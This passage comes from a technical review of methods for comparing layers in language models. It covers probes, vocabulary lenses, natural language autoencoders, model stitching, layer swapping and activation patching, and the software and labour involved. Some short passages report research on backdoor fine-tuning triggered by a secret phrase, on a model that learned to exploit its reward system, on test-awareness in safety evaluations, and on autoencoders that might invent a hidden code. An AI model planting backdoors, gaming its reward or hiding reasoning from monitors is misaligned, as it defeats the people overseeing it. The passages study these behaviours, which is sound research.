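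The rule does not hold for image models, where the feedforward neurons gave the best results most often. Reading them at the last layer recovered 42% of the best possible gain. Their activation vectors are up to four times as wide as the residual stream, which gives a probe more dimensions to use.

### When the best layer is noise

Choo and colleagues avoided choosing layers by their test scores. They picked each probe's layer using 160 separate validation requests, so one request changes accuracy by 1/160, or 0.625 points. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on whether a request needs outside information:

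| Layer | Validation accuracy | Correct out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 144 |
| 14 (selected) | 99.4% | 159 |
| 15 | 98.1% | 157 |
| 16–23 | 98.8% | 158 |
| 24–27 | 97.5–98.1% | 156–157 |
| 28–32 | 96.3–97.5% | 154–156 |

Layer 14 beat the next-best layer by one request. Because every layer was tested on the same requests, only those on which two layers disagree help show which is better. If two equally good layers disagree on five requests, one of them will win all five about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). So a lead must be at least six requests to be significant at the usual 5% level. Layer 14 leads layer 1 by 15 requests, but leads every later layer by five or fewer. The results support an early rise followed by a plateau, and give no good reason to prefer layer 14 to layer 20 or even layer 32.

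The other models have similar plateaus. In Mistral 7B, seven layers gave correct answers for all 160 requests on the same question. In Gemma 2 9B, ten layers between 10 and 24 tied for the highest accuracy on whether a request needs computation. Choo and colleagues broke ties by accuracy on all three questions together, which selected layer 10. Layer 10 is early in a 42-layer model, but layer 24 was just as accurate on the computation question.

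The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 160 requests come from only 20 scenarios, with eight related requests each. A researcher could resample whole scenarios, select the best layer each time and report the range of selected layers instead of a single layer.

### Reading a layer through the model's vocabulary

A vocabulary lens doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U as if the remaining layers did not exist:

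$$\text{scores}_l = W_U\, \text{Norm}(h_l)$$

If "Paris" gets the highest score at layer 20, a researcher might conclude that the model's answer is fixed by then. The method often gives sensible results because the residual stream carries h_l forward to the output. But it assumes that what the later layers add doesn't change the ranking of words.

This assumption is least reliable in early layers, because many later layers will still add to their output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens works poorly on several families of models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. A layer that seems only to repeat the input may therefore contain a prediction in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

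Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

$$\text{scores}_l = W_U\, \text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training makes the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. If later layers always add the same vector, for example, b_l can supply that vector. Belrose and colleagues found that this lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had less systematic bias.

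The objection to probes also applies to the tuned lens's learned correction. After "New", the tuned lens could learn that "York" is a likely next word even if the layer has encoded only "New". A correct answer at an early layer therefore shows that the layer contains enough information to predict the output, but it does not show that the model has already made that prediction. The shape of the curve over depth is also partly guaranteed, because the logit lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer. Both kinds of lens produce only scores for single tokens, and they favour information about the next token over anything else the layer contains.

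Newer lenses use the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The word directions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* come from this kind of lens. These lenses account for later layers, but only for small changes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, announced a Jacobian lens in July 2026 and a revised version in October.

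### Turning an activation into a description and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces full descriptions of activations instead of single words. The method, which Anthropic released in May 2026, uses two modified copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's vector and generates a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor takes only those paragraphs as input and predicts the original activation.

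The two copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the texts behind the activations. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description, and reinforcement learning rewards the descriptions that give the closest match. The reconstructor improves at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier style, because otherwise the two copies could develop a code that people can't read.

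The main measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Scores for three Claude models rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against a hidden code in the descriptions.

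A high score still doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true.

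Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show how well a reconstructor can do just by identifying the text. They trained one on the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it scored 0.64. A version of the autoencoder that reads 12 positions at once scored about 0.8, but its descriptions quoted about 11 consecutive tokens of the text on average, so much of its score could come from copying. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter zero point, the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. It also describes a case in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

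The descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

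They could check these claims only because they had the text. A claim about what the model believes or intends is much harder to verify. For example, the idea that a situation was a test appeared in descriptions more often on safety evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a model that only detected artificial wording would produce the same pattern. Editing a description gives better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

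Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. They tested whether descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B revealed when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Performance on both tests improved over the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they added this reward only for a short final phase. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate.

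### Comparing descriptions from different layers

Most of these autoencoders read a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them at two depths on a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. Descriptions from just before the midpoint mentioned the reward system, while those from the later layer mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Earlier work had also found features for the reward system only in the middle layers. But each depth had its own verbaliser, so the difference could come partly from how the verbalisers were trained.

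Using one verbaliser for all layers avoids that problem but creates another. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and then gave it activations from other layers. When they inserted a known concept at layer 12, descriptions mentioned it more often if the activation came from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The later layers may have weakened the concept, or it may still have been present but left out of a short description in favour of other content.

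They then built a version that reads layers 8 to 35 together. It detected inserted concepts better, but it writes one description for all 28 layers, so a reader can't tell which layer a claim came from. Its reward still depends on reconstructing only layer 24.

Reconstruction scores are also hard to compare across layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the variance in the formula is 1 − ‖h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose this average has length 0.4 at one layer and 0.9 at another, where the vectors point in similar directions. The variances are then 0.84 and 0.19. Errors of 0.21 and 0.095 give scores of 0.75 and 0.50, so the second layer gets the lower score even though its error is less than half as large.

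Inserted concepts are the most promising basis for comparing layers, because the researcher knows which concept was inserted. For a fair test, the researcher would train a separate autoencoder at each layer with the same budget and several random seeds, then count how often each autoencoder's output mentions the inserted concept and how often it mentions concepts that nobody inserted.

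## Testing a comparison by changing the model

To test how the rest of a model uses a layer's activations, researchers change part of the computation and measure the effect on the output. Similarity scores and probes don't show this. Researchers can feed one model's activations into another model (stitching), copy activations from one input into the processing of another (activation patching), or delete, repeat or swap layers.

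### Stitching two models together

A stitched model runs the first l layers of model f, then a simple map φ, then the layers of model g after layer m:

$$\text{stitched}(x) = g_{>m}\big(\varphi(f_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

Researchers freeze both models and train only φ, usually a matrix plus a constant vector. Task-loss training adjusts φ until the stitched model predicts well. Direct matching instead adjusts φ to bring its output as close as possible to g's own activations at layer m.

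In 2023, Brown and colleagues used task-loss training to compare small language models with three or four layers. Some used GeLU, a common nonlinear function, in their feedforward steps. Others used SoLU, which its designers hoped would make neurons easier to interpret. At every layer, feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse, so the researchers suggested that GeLU activations may contain strictly more useful information.

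CKA is symmetric, so it cannot reveal such a difference. Brown and colleagues included CKA grids for the same models to show that the score measures how far apart the activations are, not how useful they are for prediction.

Their control experiment suggests another possible cause. Stitching a model into itself should not reduce performance, since φ can leave the activations unchanged, but GeLU models did worse on this test than SoLU models. It may therefore be harder to train a stitch into a GeLU model, whichever model the activations come from. Both mixed pairs did worse than GeLU stitched into itself, so this difficulty cannot explain the whole drop in performance, but it could explain part of the difference between the two directions.

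In another experiment, they joined BERT models directly, without training a map between them. The models had all started from the same pretrained weights, but ten relied on a shared-word shortcut more than the other ten did. Joining a model from one group to a model from the other barely lowered accuracy in the early layers but clearly lowered it in the last quarter. Joining models within a group barely lowered accuracy at any depth. CKA separated the groups at the same depth, so the two methods agree here.

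Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching on larger models. They fixed a layer in the smaller model, chose its partner in the larger one by SVCCA similarity score, and tested the match by stitching. The table gives the loss (lower is better) on web text.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
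|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues regard these losses as close to those of the original models. Still, every stitched model did worse than both of the models it was made from, although the one stitched from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium nearly matched GPT-2 small. The larger model's later layers could use the smaller model's activations but could not make up for what those activations lacked.

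The 2B model's smaller width is probably not the main obstacle. When the researchers mapped the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's space and back again, the 9B model's loss rose only from 2.36 to 2.66. The narrower space can therefore hold most of the information the 9B model uses. This doesn't show that the 2B model has the same information, because the researchers also trained the two maps to undo each other.

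*Ventriloquist LLMs* concludes that linear compatibility exists only at the end of the network, which seems to contradict these results. It mapped activations from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3-8B and got 70% accuracy on multiple-choice questions with activations from the last layer, but 0% with activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. However, it sent the mapped activations straight to Llama's output head, while Chen and colleagues let the receiving model run its remaining layers. Llama's own middle-layer activations might also fail if sent straight to its output head, so the 0% scores are weak evidence that the middle layers are incompatible.

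### When the map does the work

A stitch may succeed because of φ. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one small image network could be stitched into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitches were producing unusual activations that happened to give the right answers.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) confirmed this suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They stitched layers of the same image network together and checked whether each layer was its own best match. When they trained the stitches on task loss, only 64% of layers in a ResNet and 24% in a vision transformer were. With direct matching, every layer was. They also trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations, and these could often distinguish them almost perfectly from the output of the task-trained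 stitches.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give a more extreme example. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. Then they stitched the first into the second, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy although the patches contained no digits, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Even ten clusters of random noise worked as a source. The stitch only had to move the ten clusters to places that the second network classifies as ten different digits.

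Predicting one of tens of thousands of possible tokens makes such tricks harder but doesn't rule them out. A task-trained stitch therefore shows only that some simple map lets the second model produce the right outputs. Direct matching gives better evidence that the second model can use the first model's activations in roughly the form it normally receives.

Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity treat failure after task-loss training as evidence that two layers are functionally different. Smith and colleagues reply that training may not have found a good map. Direct matching mostly avoids this problem because researchers can calculate the best linear map exactly. But direct matching minimises the average distance between activations, so it can miss a direction along which activations vary little, even if later layers depend on it.

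Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test for image networks. They adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the first network as a real picture does. They train the stitch on these artificial images and test it on real ones. If the second network responds differently to the artificial images, the stitch learns the wrong correspondence and scores badly. The test distinguished networks that relied on different cues, including pairs that ordinary stitching had rated as similar. The method would be harder to apply to text, because researchers can't adjust tokens by small amounts.

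### Deleting, swapping and replacing layers

Two layers can be interchangeable in one sense and not in another. Suppose layer f adds the tense of a sentence to the residual stream, layer g adds whether the subject is plural, and neither reads what the other wrote. These are the results of changing them:

- Swapping f and g gives h + g + f, which is the same as before.
- Replacing g with a copy of f gives h + f + f, which loses the information about number.
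- Deleting g gives h + f, which loses it too.

A harmless swap therefore shows that the order of two layers doesn't matter. It doesn't show that the model can do without either.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured the effect of swapping and replacing layers by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In every combination tested, replacing was at least as disruptive as swapping. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement had little effect for many pairs of middle layers. The divergence was 0.036 for layers 4 and 5, but 2.60 for the first two layers.

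Garcia also used the scores to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, and compared the results with those from CKA. Perplexity rose by 9.6% after deleting the layer chosen by CKA and by 2.5% after deleting the one chosen by the swap test. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. Choosing layers by replacement raised perplexity several times as much as choosing them by swaps in this model, but the two methods did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B. The swap test may be useful for choosing layers to prune, even though it doesn't directly test whether a layer can be removed.

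Deleting a layer can make its role look smaller than it is, because later layers may compensate. If layers 10 and 20 can both supply the same fact, deleting either one may do no harm, while deleting both removes the fact. A harmless deletion shows that the model can do without the layer on the texts tested, but the layer may still have contributed in the intact model. Researchers can look for compensation by deleting layers together and by checking whether later layers' updates change after a deletion.

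### Repeating layers

Deletion can also exaggerate a layer's importance, since later layers receive activations unlike those they saw in training. Repeating layers helps to detect this, because it removes no computation. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, deleted and repeated every run of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Deleting or repeating a run that crossed layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Since it collapsed even when no computation was removed, unfamiliar activations probably caused much of the damage.

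The researchers compared these results with a similarity grid based on token probabilities computed from each layer's activations, rather than on CKA. The grid also had boundaries at layers 6 and 25. The layers after 25 resembled one another, and deleting them made little difference to accuracy. But a multiple-choice test can miss other damage, as it did with the pruned models that kept their MMLU scores but got worse at mathematics.

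Repeating layers 18–22 raised accuracy without any training. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) likewise reports gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers. Running such layers again can help even if they look redundant on a heatmap. The same paper found that a model built to run one set of layers repeatedly was less tolerant of swaps than an ordinary model, so tolerance of swaps is a poor sign that a model's layers repeat the same computation.

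Westerhoff and colleagues also searched six models for sequences of skipped and repeated layers, one for each question, and found some that corrected many wrong answers. However, the search checked each attempt against the right answer, so some successes could be luck, and on MMLU-Pro the sequences fit the position of the answer rather than its content. When a trained network had to choose a sequence without knowing the answer, its first choice in the main set-up was the ordinary layer order for every model.

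### Predicting which layers fine-tuning changes

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* tested whether CKA can predict where fine-tuning will have most effect. Before fine-tuning, it averaged each layer's CKA with the two layers on either side:

$$c_l = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\text{CKA}(l,l-2) + \text{CKA}(l,l-1) + \text{CKA}(l,l+1) + \text{CKA}(l,l+2)\big]$$

After fine-tuning, the researchers restored five consecutive layers to their earlier weights and measured the loss on new examples. A large loss means the changes to those layers were important. They repeated this along the whole model, for five chat or instruction-tuned models and five datasets.

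The Spearman correlation between c_l and the loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, so fine-tuning mattered most where CKA with neighbouring layers was low. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlation was only −0.31 to 0.15, so the relationship may depend on earlier instruction training.

The strong correlations rest on fewer independent data points than there are layers. A 32-layer model has 28 groups of five consecutive layers, but neighbouring groups share four layers. Both curves therefore vary smoothly, and two smooth curves with a bump in the same place correlate strongly even if the bumps have unrelated causes.

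Two further experiments used the CKA values to choose which layers to train. In the first, fine-tuning only the five layers with the lowest average CKA reduced loss more than fine-tuning the five with the highest. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that taught it to give harmful answers after a secret phrase. The attack succeeded 35% of the time when all layers were trained, 17.7% when the five highest-CKA layers were frozen, and 9% when the five lowest-CKA layers were frozen.

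These experiments show that the choice of layers matters, but they don't show that CKA is the reason, because the layers also differed in depth. In this model, the low CKA values were mainly at layers 8 to 14 and the high ones at later layers. A fairer test would compare layers at similar depths with different CKA values. The restoration test measures how much fine-tuning's changes to a layer matter, which can differ from how much the layer matters to the model as a whole.

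### Why many middle layers make similar updates

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest why changing one middle layer often does little harm. In Pythia-410M, they measured the angle by which each layer turned a token's vector. For 99.6% of tokens, most middle layers turned the vector by similarly small angles. The vectors of the other 0.4% hardly turned there, and those the researchers checked belonged to the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

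The researchers then fitted the losses of about 200 models of different widths and depths. The part of the loss that depended on the number of layers, L, fell roughly as 1/L, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. They explain this as the result of averaging across layers. If each layer estimates the same overall change with independent errors, the error of the average shrinks as 1/√L. Near the best solution, loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss shrinks as 1/L.

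Another possibility is that layers take successive steps along a smooth path. In small artificial networks, this gave an exponent of about 3 after full training but near 1 when training was incomplete, so the exponent alone isn't enough to choose between the explanations. Liu and colleagues also found that successive updates in language models pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path.

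However, the layers are similar mainly in the size of their updates. Layers with different functions could make equally large updates in unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show what individual layers do, and that layers may form groups with different functions and average out errors only within each group.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can show which layers and tokens carry the information behind a particular answer. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should continue with "Seattle". They first corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model failed. Then they restored one activation from the original run, at one token and one layer, and measured the probability of "Seattle". A common way to express the effect is

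$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability is 0.8 in the original run, 0.1 after corruption and 0.45 after patching, recovery is 0.5.

Two groups of layers had a large effect. Liu and colleagues interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle, and the later group as extracting "Seattle" in the context of "downtown". The test reproduced an older experiment and used only one prompt, so it illustrates the idea of functional groups but doesn't show how common they are.

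Part of any such result follows from the experiment's design. After the final layer, the output depends only on the last token's residual stream, so restoring that stream always brings back the original answer, and restoring an earlier token's stream has no effect. The depth at which the effect moves from the subject to the last token is the informative part of the result.

A successful restoration shows that an activation is enough to bring back the answer in that corrupted run. To test whether the activation is necessary in the original run, researchers patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the original. If two places hold the same information, restoring either one may bring back the answer, while corrupting only one may leave the answer unchanged.

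The patched model can also enter a state that no ordinary text would produce. Taking activations from a second real prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, keeps each vector normal, but their combination may still be abnormal. Some positions are especially risky to patch. In Cárdenas Piepereit's transfers between models, overwriting the first token ruined the output. A useful control is to patch in activations from a different prompt with the same answer. If that also disrupts the output, the patching itself is probably causing some of the effect.

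Patching can also refine a deletion test. Deleting layer 11 has the same effect as replacing its output activations with its input activations. Researchers can make this replacement one token at a time, and may find that a layer that seems dispensable on average is essential at the last word of a name.

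## The software and the manual work

Scoring, probing and patching all start by recording a model's activations. Free software now handles most of the recording and arithmetic, but researchers still have to choose the texts, pooling rule, layers and score, and interpret the output.

### Recording the activations

Most open models run on Transformers, a code library from Hugging Face. TransformerLens, a widely used recording tool, originally replaced that code with its developers' own version of each architecture, written in a common format. An experiment written for GPT-2 therefore also ran on Llama, but rewriting each new architecture took a lot of work and could introduce errors. The version released in April 2026 instead keeps the Hugging Face code and adds uniform names for the recording points (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*).

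The new version also returns different activations by default. For models like GPT-2, the old version adjusted the weights so that the d numbers in each residual stream vector averaged zero. It also moved the learned rescaling that follows each normalisation into the next weight matrix. Both adjustments change the recorded activations but not the model's predictions. The new version makes these adjustments only if the user switches on a compatibility mode, so the same model and texts can give a different CKA after an upgrade.

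Another tool, nnsight, has always used the original code. It works with custom architectures, and researchers can run the same experiment on their own computer or on NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. But researchers have to handle the differences between models on their own. Dumas notes in *nnterp* (2025) that the list of layers has one name in GPT-2 and another in Llama.

Updates to Transformers can also break experiments. From version 4.54, layers in Llama and Qwen returned a plain array of activations instead of a bundle that contained it. Code that took the bundle's first item could then return activations for only the first text in the batch, without an error message. Dumas reports that the change caused such bugs in many experiments. His library, nnterp, adds uniform names to nnsight and tests each model as it loads. The tests caught this bug on the first day, though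 he describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees.

| Tool | Coverage | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.0 | 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release | Whether to adjust the weights |
| nnsight | Hugging Face models and custom architectures | Each model's layer names and output formats |
| nnterp | More than 50 model variants | Errors that its basic tests miss |
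| vLLM-Lens | Models of up to a trillion parameters | Anything outside the residual stream |
| interp-engine | More than 50 validated models, 34 recording points | The design of the analysis |

The last two tools build on vLLM, software for running models quickly. *vLLM-Lens* describes a test in which researchers recorded one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model while it generated 1,000 answers. The vLLM-Lens tool was 8 times as fast as plain Transformers and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. But its developers had tuned it on the same computers, and an upcoming version of nnsight matched it on one graphics card. The advantage may also differ when researchers compare layers, since they usually feed in fixed texts and don't need the model to write anything.

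Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing* how Neuronpedia checked interp-engine by comparing its outputs with those of Transformers and other recording tools. The comparison revealed several incorrect outputs in the other tools. A researcher can run a small version of this check by recording one text with two tools and comparing the outputs before recording thousands of texts with either.

### One name, several scores

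In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) compared the code for CKA in five published repositories and needed 12 names to describe what it computed. The versions differed in the kernel, how they estimated HSIC, and whether they returned CKA or its arccosine, which is a distance. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) notes that some researchers report 1 − CKA.

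The square and the rectangle from the four-input example show how far apart these values can be. All of them use a linear kernel:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.71 |
| Centred tables without their diagonals | 0.59 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.51 |
| 1 − ordinary CKA | 0.29 |
| Arccosine of ordinary CKA | 0.78 |

The last two are easy to convert back, but the first three are not, because the gaps between them depend on the data. Cloos and colleagues tested the variants on 100 pairs of artificial datasets and found that no simple rescaling turned one into another. Their datasets had only 40 rows and 20 columns, so the choice of estimator matters more than it would with 10,000 texts, though more texts would not remove the differences between kernels.

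Their library collects about 100 similarity measures from 14 packages and gives two implementations the same name only if both return the same numbers. They expect the names to change as new variants appear. Researchers who use the library still have to choose a variant, but they can state exactly which one they used.

### Browsing tools and combined libraries

Neuronpedia shows the features inside models and the texts that activate them. It added Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b in late 2025, and Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, in January 2026. Users can browse features only for layers where someone has already trained and uploaded them. For projections, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues released Emblaze in 2022. It animates points as they move between two plots in a notebook, while LayerFlow draws lines between the plots. Users of both tools have to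 decide whether a movement means anything.

Other libraries combine several steps. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) records activations at a layer the user chooses, learns recurring patterns in them, labels these patterns and estimates how much each one affects the output. It offers 15 ways to learn the patterns and three ways to label them, and the user sets the number of patterns. Poché, Mullor and colleagues tested it on more than 15 architectures. Because the library is designed to explain predictions, a researcher comparing layers would have to repeat the process at each layer and match up the results.

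Researchers often have to rename components and convert formats by hand when they move data between libraries. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework that connects recording, probing and intervention in one sequence. When the team used it to repeat a published study of how Llama-2 represents truth, the main effects were 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Probe accuracies differed from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points, which is more than many of the differences between layers that researchers interpret.

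### Comparing two models by hand

Suppose a researcher wants to compare Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 texts.

The two models split text into different tokens. This causes no problem if the researcher pools each text into one vector, but to compare individual words, the researcher has to use character positions to find the last token of each word in both models, and drop words whose boundaries don't match. Software also adds padding tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and a researcher who uses last-token pooling may record the padding by mistake.

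Storage depends mostly on how many tokens the researcher keeps. With one pooled vector per text in 16-bit numbers, Llama needs

$$10{,}000 \text{ texts} \times 32 \text{ layers} \times 4{,}096 \text{ dimensions} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ GB}$$

The table assumes 500 tokens per text. The last row assumes that every recording point is as wide as the residual stream.

| What the researcher keeps | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
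|---|---|---|
| One vector per text | 2.6 GB | 3.0 GB |
| A sample of 1 million tokens | 262 GB | 301 GB |
| Every token | 1.3 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Every token at 11 points per layer | 14 TB | 17 TB |

Pooled vectors fit on a laptop, but changing the pooling rule means running the models again. The largest projects need far more storage. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the researchers who built the original Gemma Scope saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 20,000 terabytes.

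Next, the researcher has to check what each layer number refers to. The Transformers library returns the token vectors from before the first layer as item 0, so Llama's 32 layers produce 33 items. Liu and Han also found that the last item for GPT-2 Small, unlike the others, is taken after the model's final normalisation. This alone could produce a sharp edge at the end of a heatmap.

The heatmap has 1,344 cells (32 × 42). Projecting every layer of both models separately produces 74 plots, or 222 if the researcher tries three perplexities. With 400 clusters per layer, there are 29,600 clusters to name. At two minutes each, naming them all would take almost 25 forty-hour weeks, so in practice people name only a sample.

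The two-minute figure is an assumption. Published measurements of this kind of labour seem to be rare, and Bayat Makou and colleagues state that they did not measure completion times or error rates. They found that one step took 10 statements of code in their framework and 14 in nnsight, but they acknowledge that this count does not measure usability.

### Seventy-two analyses of the same data

The researcher could reasonably use any of three pooling rules, four similarity scores, three sets of texts and two ways of normalising the activations, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible analyses. If there were no real effect and each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive, 3.6 of them would be significant on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5% if the analyses were independent. That chance is lower in practice because the analyses share data, but a researcher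 who reports only the clearest result can still easily mislead readers.

In a well-known example from brain imaging, seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same dataset. No two teams used the same workflow, and their results differed.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much such choices matter in speech models. They used vowels because phoneticians can measure how vowels relate to one another from the sound alone, which gave them a reference independent of the models. Using RSA, they tested whether trained models matched this reference better than simple sound features did. The trained models scored 0.0545 higher on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

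The choice of vowels changed this lead more than any other choice they tested. Two random selections of five English vowel categories would give leads that differed by 0.146 on average. RSA is bound to be unstable with five categories, because they give only ten distances. The ranking of the 27 representations was much steadier with 14 categories. The rank correlation between two random selections was 0.93 with 14 categories and 0.54 with five.

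Merging 28 vowel categories into 12 raised all the scores, especially those of weak models. Reporting the best layer of each model also favoured deep models over sound features, which have only one layer. That choice accounted for 46% of the reported margin.

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what is compared matters more than which score is used, though their results partly qualify this. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 representations almost identically, but some of these came from untrained models, which are easy to tell apart from trained ones. Without the untrained models, the rank correlations between scores on English fell to between 0.64 and 0.86.

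Language model studies that use one row per text have no categories to group, so only the choice of texts matters in the same way. Grouping becomes a problem when researchers average over prompts, as in the study of prompts about housing.

Splitting the same texts differently can also change the result. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility (2026)* tests how reliably researchers can find a concept's direction in a model's activations. For a 12-billion-parameter model on English, agreement was 0.473 with the main split, the lowest of 20 splits, and the median was 0.717. For another model on Yoruba, no layer qualified for analysis with the main split, but at least one did in 14 of the 20 splits.

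Researchers can fix their choices in advance or report the results of all 72 analyses. They can't use a quick check to tell which choices are harmless. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that a filter for short sounds would do the most damage where it most changed the mix of vowels, but the correlation across 15 languages was only 0.12.

### How well people label what they find

ICA Lens includes one of the more careful protocols for naming patterns in activations. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is far from a bell curve, for example with values near zero for most tokens and very large for a few. Whether the algorithm converges depends on the settings. It met a strict stopping rule in two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers with raw activations, and in eight after Liu and Han scaled every vector to length 1.

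The researchers drew 150 directions at random from three small models. For each direction, an expert annotator read the texts with the strongest activations and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote new prompts that should activate the direction and similar prompts that should not, and revised the label until it matched the results. One direction labelled "After" scored about −22 on the word "after" in two test sentences, but only −1.0 and 1.5 when other words replaced it.

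The annotators found a label for 142 of the 150 directions and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. A second expert tested those 127 with new prompts and judged 121 supported, six partly supported and none wrong.

This is good evidence that the labels predict what activates each direction. It doesn't show that two people would independently choose the same label, because the second expert saw the first's label before testing it. The audit also left out the 23 less certain cases, so it fully confirmed labels for 81% of the original sample.

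A supported label can still be much too broad. The second expert scored the label "Scientific research, Citation" 9 out of 10, but narrowed it to mean the final full stop after the title in a scientific reference. If one annotator used the broad label at layer 7 and another used the narrow one at layer 8, the layers would seem to encode different things.

User studies of the tools are scarcer, and LayerFlow's had only four participants. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that almost all evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other methods, mainly ones that highlight the most important parts of an input. In those studies, ordinary users thought the model relied on highlighted regions that it did not use, and machine learning practitioners trusted the output too much. Users of heatmaps and projections may make similar mistakes, but the studies did not test this.

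### Generated labels and difference reports

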